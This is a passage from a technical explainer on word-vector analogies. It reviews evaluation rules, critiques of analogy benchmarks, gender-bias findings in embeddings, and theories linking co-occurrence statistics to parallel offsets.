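On a third data set, SemEval 2012, the direction rule scored 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for the usual rule. In this test, a program rates how well given word pairs exemplify a relation, so it doesn't have to search the vocabulary for a related word. The offsets evidently carry some information about relations, but their direction alone predicts the missing word poorly.

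The sum of three cosines has a further weakness, which is that one large cosine can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is *London* : *England* :: *Baghdad* : ?. They proposed multiplying and dividing the cosines instead, with a small constant ε = 0.001 to prevent division by zero:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a) + \varepsilon}$$

The cosines below come from their count-based PMI vectors:

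| Candidate | Cosine with *England* | Cosine with *London* | Cosine with *Baghdad* | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Mosul* scores higher than *Iraq* under addition because it is closer to *Baghdad*. *Iraq* and *England* are both countries, so *Iraq*'s cosine with *England* is more than 50% larger than *Mosul*'s, but this adds only 0.018 to a sum. The difference has a larger effect under multiplication, which compares ratios.

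The new rule raised the accuracy of the count-based vectors on the Google set from 45.1% to 68.2%, but that of word2vec only from 62.7% to 66.7%. Word2vec may have gained less partly because its cosines can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first convert them to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving, which makes their ratios more alike. For the Baghdad question, the paper's printed word2vec scores match the unconverted cosines and put *Iraq* first, but after the conversion *Mosul* would still win, by 0.87 to 0.83.

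With the multiplicative rule, the count-based vectors slightly outperform word2vec on the Google set. The regularities are therefore already present in the co-occurrence counts and come from the statistics of text.

### Correct answers from neighbours

The additive rule can give the right answer when the two offsets point in opposite directions. Here are some invented vectors, all of length 1 (to two decimal places):

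- *banana* = (1, 0, 0)
- *bananas* = (0.98, 0, 0.20)
- *dog* = (0, 1, 0)
- *dogs* = (0, 0.98, −0.20)
- *cat* = (0, 0.80, −0.60)

From *banana* to *bananas*, the third number rises by 0.20, and from *dog* to *dogs* it falls by 0.20. The cosine of the two offsets is −0.99, so these vectors have no common plural direction. For the question *banana* : *bananas* :: *dog* : ?, the scores are as follows:

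| Candidate | Cosine with *dog* | Minus cosine with *banana* | Plus cosine with *bananas* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| *dogs* | 0.98 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| *cat* | 0.80 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

The vectors for *banana* and *bananas* almost cancel, so the calculated point is close to *dog*. The program excludes *dog* and returns its nearest neighbour, *dogs*, which counts as correct. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it would also give *dogs*.

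Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens in real vectors by testing rules that ignore part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of *b* and ignores *a* and *a*\*. Another ignores only *a* and returns the word closest to *b* + *a*\*. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it. For plurals in the Google set, the nearest neighbour of *b* was correct 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset gave the correct answer 45% of the time.

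Linzen compared three word2vec models that differed only in their context windows. The last two columns come from subtracting the advantages that the paper reports:

| Window on each side | Full rule | Ignoring *a* | Nearest neighbour of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The full rule beat these simpler rules on every relation that Linzen examined in detail, so the offset does contribute something, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much. Of the three models, the one with the narrowest window has the lowest accuracy but gains the most from the offset. If the neighbour alone gives the right answer, the question doesn't test whether the offset is consistent.

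Linzen's other control was to reverse each question. *Debug* : *debugging* :: *scream* : ? becomes *debugging* : *debug* :: *screaming* : ?, which uses the same offset backwards. If the score measured only the offsets, reversing the questions wouldn't change it, but it fell by 0.11 on average. It fell most for cities and states, from 0.69 to 0.17, because a state has many cities and the reversed question therefore has many reasonable answers. That doesn't explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals. Across relations, the changes in the rule's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the accuracy of the nearest neighbour of *b*.

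Other evidence suggests that closeness matters. Rogers, Drozd and Li found in 2017 that accuracy is higher when the two words of a pair have similar vectors. Rogers and colleagues later compared 60 sets of vectors and found that those that scored higher on BATS also scored higher on tests of similarity and relatedness. They take this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than Linzen's controls, because better training could improve all of these scores.

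Accuracy varies greatly from one relation to another. These figures are for Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors with the multiplicative rule, and the examples and numbers of questions come from Linzen:

| Relation | Example | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | *Athens*, *Greece* | 506 | 91% |
| Nationalities | *Albania*, *Albanian* | 1,599 | 89% |
| Comparatives | *bad*, *worse* | 1,332 | 86% |
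| World capitals | *Abuja*, *Nigeria* | 4,524 | 78% |
| Gender | *boy*, *girl* | 506 | 76% |
| Plurals | *banana*, *bananas* | 1,332 | 72% |
| Cities and states | *Chicago*, *Illinois* | 2,467 | 57% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | *amazing*, *amazingly* | 992 | 24% |
| Currencies | *Algeria*, *dinar* | 866 | 15% |

Relations that test grammar and relations that test knowledge of the world both include high and low scores, so that division doesn't explain the pattern. Many wrong answers are also generic neighbours. For cities and states, the program wrongly returned *Fresno* 82 times. About 39% of word2vec's errors were repetitions like this, where the program returned the same wrong word at least ten times for one relation.

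### Leaving out the question words

The score also depends heavily on step 3, the exclusion of the three question words. When Linzen left this step out, the closest word was *b* in 93% of cases and *a*\* in 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested GloVe vectors of several sizes on the Google set, with and without exclusion and with and without scaling the vectors to length 1:

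| Dimensions | Usual procedure | No scaling | No exclusion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 18.0% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 49.9% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 25.9% |

Scaling matters even though the cosine in step 4 ignores length, because the lengths of *a*, *a*\* and *b* affect the direction of *b* − *a* + *a*\*. If *b* is much longer than the other two, the offset hardly changes its direction. Schluter argues that scaling distorts the original vectors and so makes much of the success in analogy tests misleading. Scaling more than doubles the score for vectors with 50 dimensions. For the more common 300 dimensions, it adds 6.5 percentage points, whereas exclusion adds more than 50.

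Why does *b* win so often if the program may return it? For vectors of length 1, the score of the right answer *b*\* minus the score of *b* itself is

$$(b^* - b)\cdot(a^* - a) - \big(1 - \cos(b, b^*)\big)$$

The right answer wins only if the dot product of the two offsets is greater than 1 − cos(*b*, *b*\*). That quantity is half the squared length of *b*\* − *b*. If both offsets have the same length, one can divide by its square, and the condition becomes

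$$\cos(b^* - b,\; a^* - a) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The program therefore returns *b* unless the two offsets have a cosine above 0.5. In real vectors the cosine is usually much lower. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) derived a condition close to the first one. Using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, it found mean cosines between offsets of 0.295 for inflection in BATS and 0.031 for lexicographic relations.

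This condition helps with a disagreement about the cause. Schluter suggests that the two words of a pair are often so close that the offset is almost zero. Fournier and colleagues object that the offset's length can't be the problem, because *a*\* − *a* is about as long as the offset needed to get from *b* to *b*\*. They also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. Even similar words can have offsets this long, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. When the two offsets are equally long, their length cancels out of the condition, and only their directions matter.

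Real offsets are thus much longer than those in the banana example, but the word closest to *b* can still have the highest score. This happens when *a* and *a*\* are about equally close to all the plausible candidates, because their two cosines then cancel in the score.

Linzen argues that exclusion is a rule added to the program and so is not evidence of how the vectors are arranged, while accepting the defence that people would not answer *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ? with *king* either. Exclusion also makes some questions impossible to answer. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, give the examples of *split*, which is its own past tense, and *Singapore*, which is its own capital. BATS includes questions about the languages of countries and the colours of things, where *a*\* may be the right answer because, for example, two countries share a language.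 This is probably why word2vec's accuracy on encyclopedic relations in BATS is no higher with exclusion (0.198) than without it (0.203), while for inflection it is 0.686 with exclusion and 0.099 without.

Parallel lines in a plot don't show that word representations match each country with its own capital. Papers often support analogies with two-dimensional plots in which lines from countries to their capitals run roughly parallel. These plots are usually made with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the plotted points vary most. If the plot contains only countries and capitals, and each group forms a cluster, the main direction will run from one cluster to the other. The lines will then look roughly parallel even if half the capitals are paired with the wrong countries.

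### Using classes of words

If the offset rule is a poor test, the vectors might contain more information about relations than it can find. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka proposed another rule in 2016, called LRCos. It uses all the known pairs for a relation instead of one. For capitals, a logistic regression learns to distinguish capitals from other words, and the program then returns the word with the highest value of

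$$P(x \text{ is a capital}) \times \cos(x, b)$$

For *Japan*, LRCos looks for a word that resembles other capitals and is close to *Japan*. Rogers and colleagues used LRCos in 2018 as the best method available. They cite Drozd and colleagues' work as evidence that the offset rule underestimates the semantic information in word vectors.

However, LRCos doesn't use an offset. Good results show that a classifier can identify capitals from their vectors and that countries are closer to their own capitals than to other capitals, but not that a single direction leads from each country to its capital. The formula includes the closeness between *b* and the answer, so the method can't distinguish the relation between two words from their closeness.

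### Comparing offsets with shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues took the opposite approach and measured the offsets directly, without asking the program to find a word. They begin by splitting the score of the right answer into three parts. Writing *o*ₐ for *a*\* − *a* and *o*ᵦ for *b*\* − *b*, the dot product of *b*\* with the calculated point is

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

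The first part measures how close *b* is to its partner *b*\*, and only the second compares the two offsets. The third doesn't depend on *b*\*. In the Google News vectors, the first part was the largest, and the second was positive but almost always smaller.

A small positive cosine between offsets could still reflect a real regularity, so it has to be compared with the cosine expected if there were none. That baseline isn't naturally zero, because mismatched pairs can also have similar offsets. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. The offset from *France* to *Beijing* may then be as parallel to the offset from *China* to *Paris* as the offsets of the correct pairs are to each other. In that case the vectors separate countries from capitals but don't record which capital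 belongs to which country.

For each relation in BATS, Fournier and colleagues kept the first words in place and shuffled the second ones, avoiding the true pairs. They then asked how well the cosines between offsets distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets, drawn at random, is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means that true pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 means that they always are. These are the results for the Google News vectors:

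| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Mean cosine, words from two different relations | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Pairing consistency | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For inflection, the true offsets are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowers the mean cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the parallelism comes from the separation between two classes of words. Offsets between words with no systematic connection, taken from two different encyclopedic relations, are even more parallel than the true ones. The famous country and capital examples are encyclopedic, but the table averages over ten such relations and individual ones may do better.

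Fournier and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode linguistic regularities and that the standard test measures them badly. This is well supported for inflection, but for the two semantic groups, a consistency of 0.54 to 0.56 means that a true cosine exceeds a shuffled one only slightly more often than chance. Even the inflection offsets are far from forming a parallelogram, since a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

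Averaging over many pairs makes such a weak common direction clearer. By a formula in the paper, if 50 offsets have a mean cosine of 0.295 with one another, their average has a mean cosine of 0.56 with the individual offsets. Part of this similarity is automatic because the average includes each offset, so even 50 unrelated offsets would have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their average.

Pairing consistency is also partly related to closeness. Suppose that *France* is the sum of a vector for countries and a vector *f* for everything French, and *Paris* is the sum of a vector for capitals and the same *f*. Subtracting *France* from *Paris* removes *f* and leaves the difference between capitals and countries. Subtracting *France* from *Beijing* leaves that difference plus a vector for everything Chinese minus *f*, which makes the offset less parallel to the others. In this simple case, the shared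 *f* makes the two words of a pair similar and also makes their offset consistent. Fournier and colleagues found higher consistency for relations whose pairs are closer. But closeness alone isn't enough, since the pairs in the banana example are close and their offsets aren't consistent.

The choice of measure changes the ranking of models:

| Vectors | Accuracy, inflection | Consistency, inflection | Accuracy, encyclopedic | Consistency, encyclopedic |
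|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.686 | 0.851 | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| GloVe | 0.645 | 0.860 | 0.281 | 0.623 |
| Numberbatch | 0.360 | 0.924 | 0.056 | 0.674 |
| BERT, input vectors | 0.568 | 0.821 | 0.041 | 0.569 |
| GPT-2, input vectors | 0.119 | 0.651 | 0.014 | 0.513 |

Numberbatch combines vectors from text with a database of facts about words. It has the most consistent offsets, but its accuracy on inflection is only about half of word2vec's. Fournier and colleagues note that its high consistency agrees better with other evaluations of Numberbatch than its accuracy does. The last two rows cover only input vectors, so they are not evidence about the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2.

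### Analogies as evidence of bias

Outside research on vectors, analogies are best known for showing that the vectors contain social stereotypes. The title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) comes from an output of the additive rule on the Google News vectors. The rule treats *b* and *a*\* the same way, so the title's question is the same calculation as *man* : *woman* :: *computer programmer* : ?. The program looks for a word close to *computer programmer* and *woman* but not close to *man*.

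*Computer programmer* itself would be an obvious answer if the occupation had nothing to do with gender, but the program isn't allowed to return it. Nissim and colleagues repeated this query and two similar ones on the same vectors, with and without the exclusion:

| Query | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |
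| *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* |

They argue that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for not returning *doctor* when the program can't return it. This is right, but the answers in the last column aren't evidence that the vectors are unbiased. When question words are allowed, *man* : *king* :: *woman* : ? typically gives *king*, and nobody would conclude that *king* has no connection with gender. Allowing question words lowered accuracy on the full Google set from 74% to 21%. The program tends to return a question word whether or not the remaining words have a gender.

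Other choices also shape the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to reduce the influence of the person who asks the question, so they also used a formula that needs only one pair of words, *she* and *he*, and searches for matching pairs *x* and *y*:

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases}\cos(\textit{she} - \textit{he},\; x - y) & \text{if } \|x-y\| \le \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold δ, set to 1, keeps only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 resulting pairs. At least half of the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, and 29 stereotyped, such as *sewing* and *carpentry*. This count is better evidence than a single striking example because it shows how many of the outputs were stereotyped. But the formula can't pair *doctor* with *doctor* either, since the offset of a word from itself is zero.

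Nissim and colleagues fixed one word of the pair, *doctor*, and varied the threshold and the vocabulary size. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' settings, a threshold of 1 and the 50,000 most frequent words, the formula gave *midwife* as the counterpart for *woman*. With a threshold of 0.8 it gave *doctors*, and with 1.2 it gave *woman*. With the original threshold, it gave *nurse* when the vocabulary was 25,000 words and *gynecologist* when it was 100,000. *Gynecologist* is the 51,839th most frequent word, just outside the original vocabulary. There are no correct answers to tune these settings against, so a researcher can get a stereotyped or a harmless answer from the same vectors.

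It is also unclear which relation the query tests. *Gynecologist* could reflect a stereotype about women's occupations, or it could simply mean a doctor whose patients are women. Replacing *woman* with *dog* gives *veterinarian*, which favours the second reading, since dogs can be a vet's patients but not vets.

Researchers choose which queries to run and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined the three versions of a paper on racial and religious bias by Manzini and co-workers. In the first, Manzini and co-workers had accidentally swapped two of the groups in their queries, so the program answered the opposite of the intended question, but they still found examples that seemed to show the expected bias. In the second, the answers they reported ranked on average between second and ninth in the program's list, and in the third, one ranked around 7,000th. The vocabulary contains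 tens of thousands of words, so someone who searches far enough down the list can find an offensive answer to almost any query.

Word vectors can still be biased, and Nissim and colleagues say explicitly that they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues also give evidence of bias that doesn't depend on analogies. They measured how far the vector for each occupation on a list lies in the direction of *she* − *he*. For vectors of length 1, this amounts to comparing the occupation's cosine with *she* to its cosine with *he*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end. This measurement uses every occupation on the list, without searching the vocabulary or excluding any answers.

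The order of the occupations correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped they are. GloVe vectors trained on different text gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.81), so the result isn't specific to Google News or word2vec. *Male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, presumably because writers leave out the obvious, as in De Deyne and colleagues' example of yellow bananas. The vector for *nurse* is still closer to *female*, apparently because the word's other contexts make up for the omission.

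A direction based on a single pair of words can reflect differences other than gender. For example, *man* can also mean people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten offsets, which doesn't happen with ten random vectors. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with this direction was 0.08, which they describe as a substantial component. That description seems too strong, since random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The correlation with people's ratings is better evidence, because random deviations would not follow human stereotypes.

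The same distinction matters when researchers try to remove bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main method deletes the gender component from words that should be neutral, so that *nurse* becomes equally close to *she* and *he*. The additive rule can then no longer favour one neutral word over another because of that component, but stereotyped words may still be close together. Before the correction, *receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to gender. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg reported that methods of this kind hide systematic gender bias in word vectors without removing it. A harmless answer to an analogy query therefore doesn't prove that the correction worked.

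## Why co-occurrence statistics produce regular offsets

Bolukbasi and colleagues could delete a gender component only because pairs such as *she* and *he* have similar offsets. Word2vec is not explicitly trained to produce similar offsets. Vectors made directly from co-occurrence counts show the same regularities, so an explanation has to start with how words co-occur in the text.

Suppose that in some corpus the word *princess* is 8 times as likely as usual to occur near words for royalty, twice as likely near words for women and half as likely near words for men. If these factors multiply, the ratios for four words are as follows:

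| Word | Ratio for *princess* | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 2 |
| *queen* | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 |
| *man* | 0.5 | −1 |
| *woman* | 2 | 1 |

With the ratios, *king* − *man* + *woman* is 4 − 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, far from *queen*'s 16. With their logarithms, which are each word's PMI with *princess*, it is 2 − (−1) + 1 = 4, which equals the value for *queen*.

### The ratio condition

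The same calculation works for any context word *c*. When one subtracts the PMI values of two words, the overall frequency of *c* cancels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,c) - \mathrm{PMI}(b,c) = \log\frac{P(c \mid a)}{P(c \mid b)}$$

The rows of the PMI table for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* therefore form an exact parallelogram if, for every context word,

$$\frac{P(c \mid \textit{king})}{P(c \mid \textit{queen})} = \frac{P(c \mid \textit{man})}{P(c \mid \textit{woman})}$$

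*On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (Lee, 2015) traces this idea to Levy and Goldberg and to Pennington, Socher and Manning, who designed GloVe. For most context words, such as *sleep* or *food*, both ratios are close to 1. For words such as *dress*, *he* and *Henry*, the ratios differ from 1, and the condition requires them to be equal.

This happens when each attribute of a word multiplies the ratio by its own factor, regardless of the word's other attributes. It fails when attributes interact. If *princess* were 32 times as likely near *queen*, the sum of the logarithms would still be 4, but the actual logarithm for *queen* would be 5. *Elizabeth* is probably a case like this, because its link with *queen* comes from particular monarchs. *Queen* is also the name of a rock band, so it occurs near words like *guitar*, which we wouldn't expect from either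 *king* or *woman*.

A row of the PMI table has one number for every context word, often tens of thousands, while word2vec's vectors have a few hundred. If the condition held exactly, it would still hold after compression, because the standard method multiplies every row by the same matrix, which preserves linear equations between rows. In real text the condition holds only roughly, so a theory of offsets has to explain why it holds even roughly and what compression does to the errors.

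### A random walk through topics

Arora and co-workers (2016) tried to explain why short vectors work. In their model, a vector for the current topic drifts at random over a sphere while the text is being produced, and the words that appear tend to be those whose vectors point in a similar direction. From this they derive the probability of a single word and of two words occurring together. In Lee's summary, with a constant *a* added here for the scale,

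$$\log P(w) \approx a\|v_w\|^2 - \log Z, \qquad \log P(w,w') \approx a\|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2 - 2\log Z$$

Subtracting the logarithms for the two single words from the one for the pair removes *Z* and leaves

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,w') \approx a\left(\|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2 - \|v_w\|^2 - \|v_{w'}\|^2\right) = 2a\, v_w \cdot v_{w'}$$

In this model, the dot product of two short vectors approximates their words' PMI. Arora and co-workers show that small departures from the ratio condition have little effect, because each vector fits thousands of PMI values with a few hundred numbers, so independent errors largely average out.

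The proof assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that if they did, the PMI table would consist of patterns of equal strength, but in Wikipedia the strengths vary widely. Mimno and Thompson (2017) also found that word2vec's vectors aren't evenly spread. A more basic problem is that the model places word vectors at random, so nothing in it puts *queen* at the fourth corner of a parallelogram. The proof assumes the ratio condition separately, although that condition is the fact that most needs explaining.

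### Distances and shifted PMI

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, make no assumption about how a text comes about. They describe a parallelogram by the lengths of its sides and ask what these lengths mean in terms of co-occurrence. The answer is a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log P(x,y) = \log\big[P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid y)\big]$$

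The product in brackets is the share of *x*'s neighbours that are *y*, times the share of *y*'s neighbours that are *x*. According to their theorem, two pairs have the same offset exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The csPMI within each pair is the same, so *king* and *queen* have the same value as *man* and *woman*.
2. The csPMI across the pairs is the same, so *king* and *man* have the same value as *queen* and *woman*.
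3. The rows of the four words in the co-occurrence table lie in a plane.

The link between csPMI and length comes from expanding the squared distance between two vectors into dot products and replacing each dot product with a PMI value. The squared distance then equals a constant minus csPMI, up to a scale factor. A revised version of the paper lists the conditions for this result. The vectors must reproduce the entire PMI table exactly, and both the word vectors and the context vectors must span all the dimensions. All the words in the analogy must be equally likely to recur in their own context window. Each word's context vector must be its word vector multiplied by a constant shared by all words.

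The last assumption is very strong because it would make the distance between two words depend only on how often they occur near each other. *Ostrich* and *emu*, for example, could be close only if texts mention them together. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, the squared distance between randomly chosen words had a correlation of 0.50 with negative csPMI, so csPMI accounted for a quarter of the variance.

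The theorem also has a gap, because its three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Four points in a plane can have equal opposite sides without forming a parallelogram if two of the sides cross. For example, the offset from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is as long as the one from (3, 1) to (4, 0), and the other two sides are also equal in length, but the offsets are at right angles. The paper's proof about ratios doesn't have this gap. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly and the context vectors span the space, two offsets are equal if and only if the ratio condition holds for every context word.

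As a test, Ethayarajh and colleagues computed csPMI for the word pairs in the Google set. If a relation has a regular offset, its pairs should have similar values. Five of the 14 relations:

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Plurals | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Cities and states | 2.979 | 4,483 | 74.4% |
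| Adjectives and adverbs | 1.991 | 46 | 50.0% |
| Currencies | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

Over all 14 relations, accuracy correlated with the variance of csPMI at −0.70, as the theorem suggests. Without the currencies, the correlation weakens to −0.57. The logarithm of the median co-occurrence count predicts accuracy at least as well, with a correlation of 0.75. The test therefore can't distinguish the theorem from the simpler idea that analogies work better for words that occur together often.

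### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019) start from groups of words. Take all the places in a text where *king* and *woman* both occur in the context window, and look at which other words occur there. If *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both in general and near any particular context word *c*, then

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid \textit{king}, \textit{woman})}{P(c)} = \mathrm{PMI}(\textit{king},c) + \mathrm{PMI}(\textit{woman},c)$$

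The same holds for *queen* and *man*. If the two groups paraphrase each other, meaning that the same words occur around both, the two sums are equal for every *c*. Moving *man* to the other side gives the familiar equation. Allen and Hospedales track the errors that arise when the groups are imperfect paraphrases or the words aren't independent. Their account improves on an earlier one by Gittens and co-workers, who had to assume that all words are equally frequent. In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare.

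The account replaces one unexplained regularity with another, since it is no more obvious why *king* and *woman* should have the same neighbours as *queen* and *man* than why the offsets should match. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that the derivation works in practice. In 2021 Fournier and Dunbar reported that the paraphrases the derivation needs do not hold in real text. The error terms could still cancel, but then paraphrase would not explain the regular offsets.

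### Which patterns a model learns first

All three accounts say little about what training does when the vectors are too short to reproduce the PMI table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem exactly for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler one that behaves the same when the vectors are short, used one vector per word instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that errors count equally for all of them. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to a table *M*\*. If *r* is the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance, the entry for the pair is

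$$M^* = \frac{2(r-1)}{r+1}$$

For ratios near 1, *M*\* is almost the same as the natural logarithm of *r*. At a ratio of 2, for example, *M*\* is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. As the ratio approaches 0, PMI goes to minus infinity, but *M*\* never falls below −2. A method that fits PMI by least squares therefore uses much of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together. Fitting *M*\* instead avoids this problem.

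One can write a table like this as a sum of patterns. Each pattern (an eigenvector) assigns a number to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strong it is. A pattern might give high numbers to words about government and low ones to first names. The best vectors with *d* dimensions use the *d* strongest patterns, one per dimension. Training from small random values picks them up one after another, and the squared strength of each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve:

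$$s^2(t) = \frac{s_0^2}{e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{s_0^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)}$$

The strength of a pattern starts at a small value *s*₀² and levels off at λ after about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*₀²) units of time. If *s*₀² is 0.0001, a pattern with λ = 10 takes about 1.2 units, one with λ = 5 takes 2.2, and one with λ = 1 takes 9.2. Patterns with larger λ are learned sooner, so a large model that stops training early has nearly the same patterns as a smaller model that trains to the end.

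Karkada and colleagues compared several kinds of vectors, all with 200 dimensions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. In the last three rows, they computed the patterns from a table, without any training:

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| From *M*\* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
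| From PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| From PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The simplified model is a good substitute for word2vec, and its strongest patterns match word2vec's. The first three correspond to biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia, while the hundredth has no obvious meaning in either model.

*M*\* does far better than PMI on real analogies, even though only logarithms make the sum exact in the worked example about *princess*. The four ratios there give *M*\* values of 1.20 for *king*, 1.76 for *queen*, −0.67 for *man* and 0.67 for *woman*, so *king* − *man* + *woman* is 2.53, well above the value for *queen*. But most context words have ratios much closer to 1, where the two tables nearly agree, and *M*\*'s more sensible handling of rare pairs evidently outweighs the loss of exactness.

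For each relation, Karkada and colleagues compared the offsets of about 30 word pairs and found that they resembled random vectors with the same fixed vector added to each. This fixed vector is close to the mean offset and comes mostly from a few strong patterns. For pairs such as *went* and *going*, many of these patterns concern history or change over time. A relation can therefore appear only after the model has learned the main patterns behind it.

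As the number of dimensions grows, the common part of the offsets first becomes larger relative to the random part and then smaller, because later patterns add more noise than signal. Relations for which this ratio peaks higher also get higher analogy scores. The score often stays high after the ratio falls, because words are further apart in a space with more dimensions. The calculated point for *France* : *Paris* :: *Japan* : ? may move away from *Tokyo*, but *Tokyo* is still the nearest word. This is another reason why accuracy is a poor measure of how regular the offsets are.

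The neat order of learning depends on the simplifications. In word2vec itself, the patterns mix slightly during training. The derivation for random starting values discards some terms, and Karkada and colleagues leave a rigorous proof to future work. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model that predicts the next word and also finds that concepts emerge as the main patterns in the training data's statistics. With one way of weighting the errors, however, the model learns all the patterns at the same time, so the patterns seem to be a more general result than the order in which they are learned. The theory takes the table of co-occurrences as given, so it doesn't explain why the strongest patterns in a language should produce parallelograms.

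### Words as combinations of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues address that question with a model of the text. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and every combination of values is a word. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. An attribute of strength *s* multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by 1 + *s* if they agree on it and by 1 − *s* if they disagree. The factors for different attributes multiply, so the ratio condition holds exactly.

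Suppose that royalty has a strength of 0.64 and gender a strength of 0.25, and that there are no other attributes. *King* and *queen* agree on the first and differ on the second, so their ratio is 1.64 × 0.75, or 1.23. The table of ratios for the four words has four patterns, and with all four the word vectors are:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
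| *woman* | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| *king* | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| *queen* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The dot product of any two rows equals their ratio (for *king* and *queen*, 1 + 0.64 − 0.25 − 0.16 = 1.23). With only the first two columns, *man* and *woman* have the same vector, and so do *king* and *queen*. Adding the third column separates them, and *king* − *man* + *woman* is exactly *queen*. In the fourth column, *king* − *man* + *woman* is −1.2, while *queen* has 0.4, so adding this column puts the calculated point closer to *king* than to *queen*.

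Taking logarithms first turns the product of the factors into a sum, and the fourth column disappears. With *d* attributes, the PMI table has only one pattern per attribute, plus a constant, so parallelograms are exact however strong or weak the attributes are.

The model accounts for four observations about real vectors:

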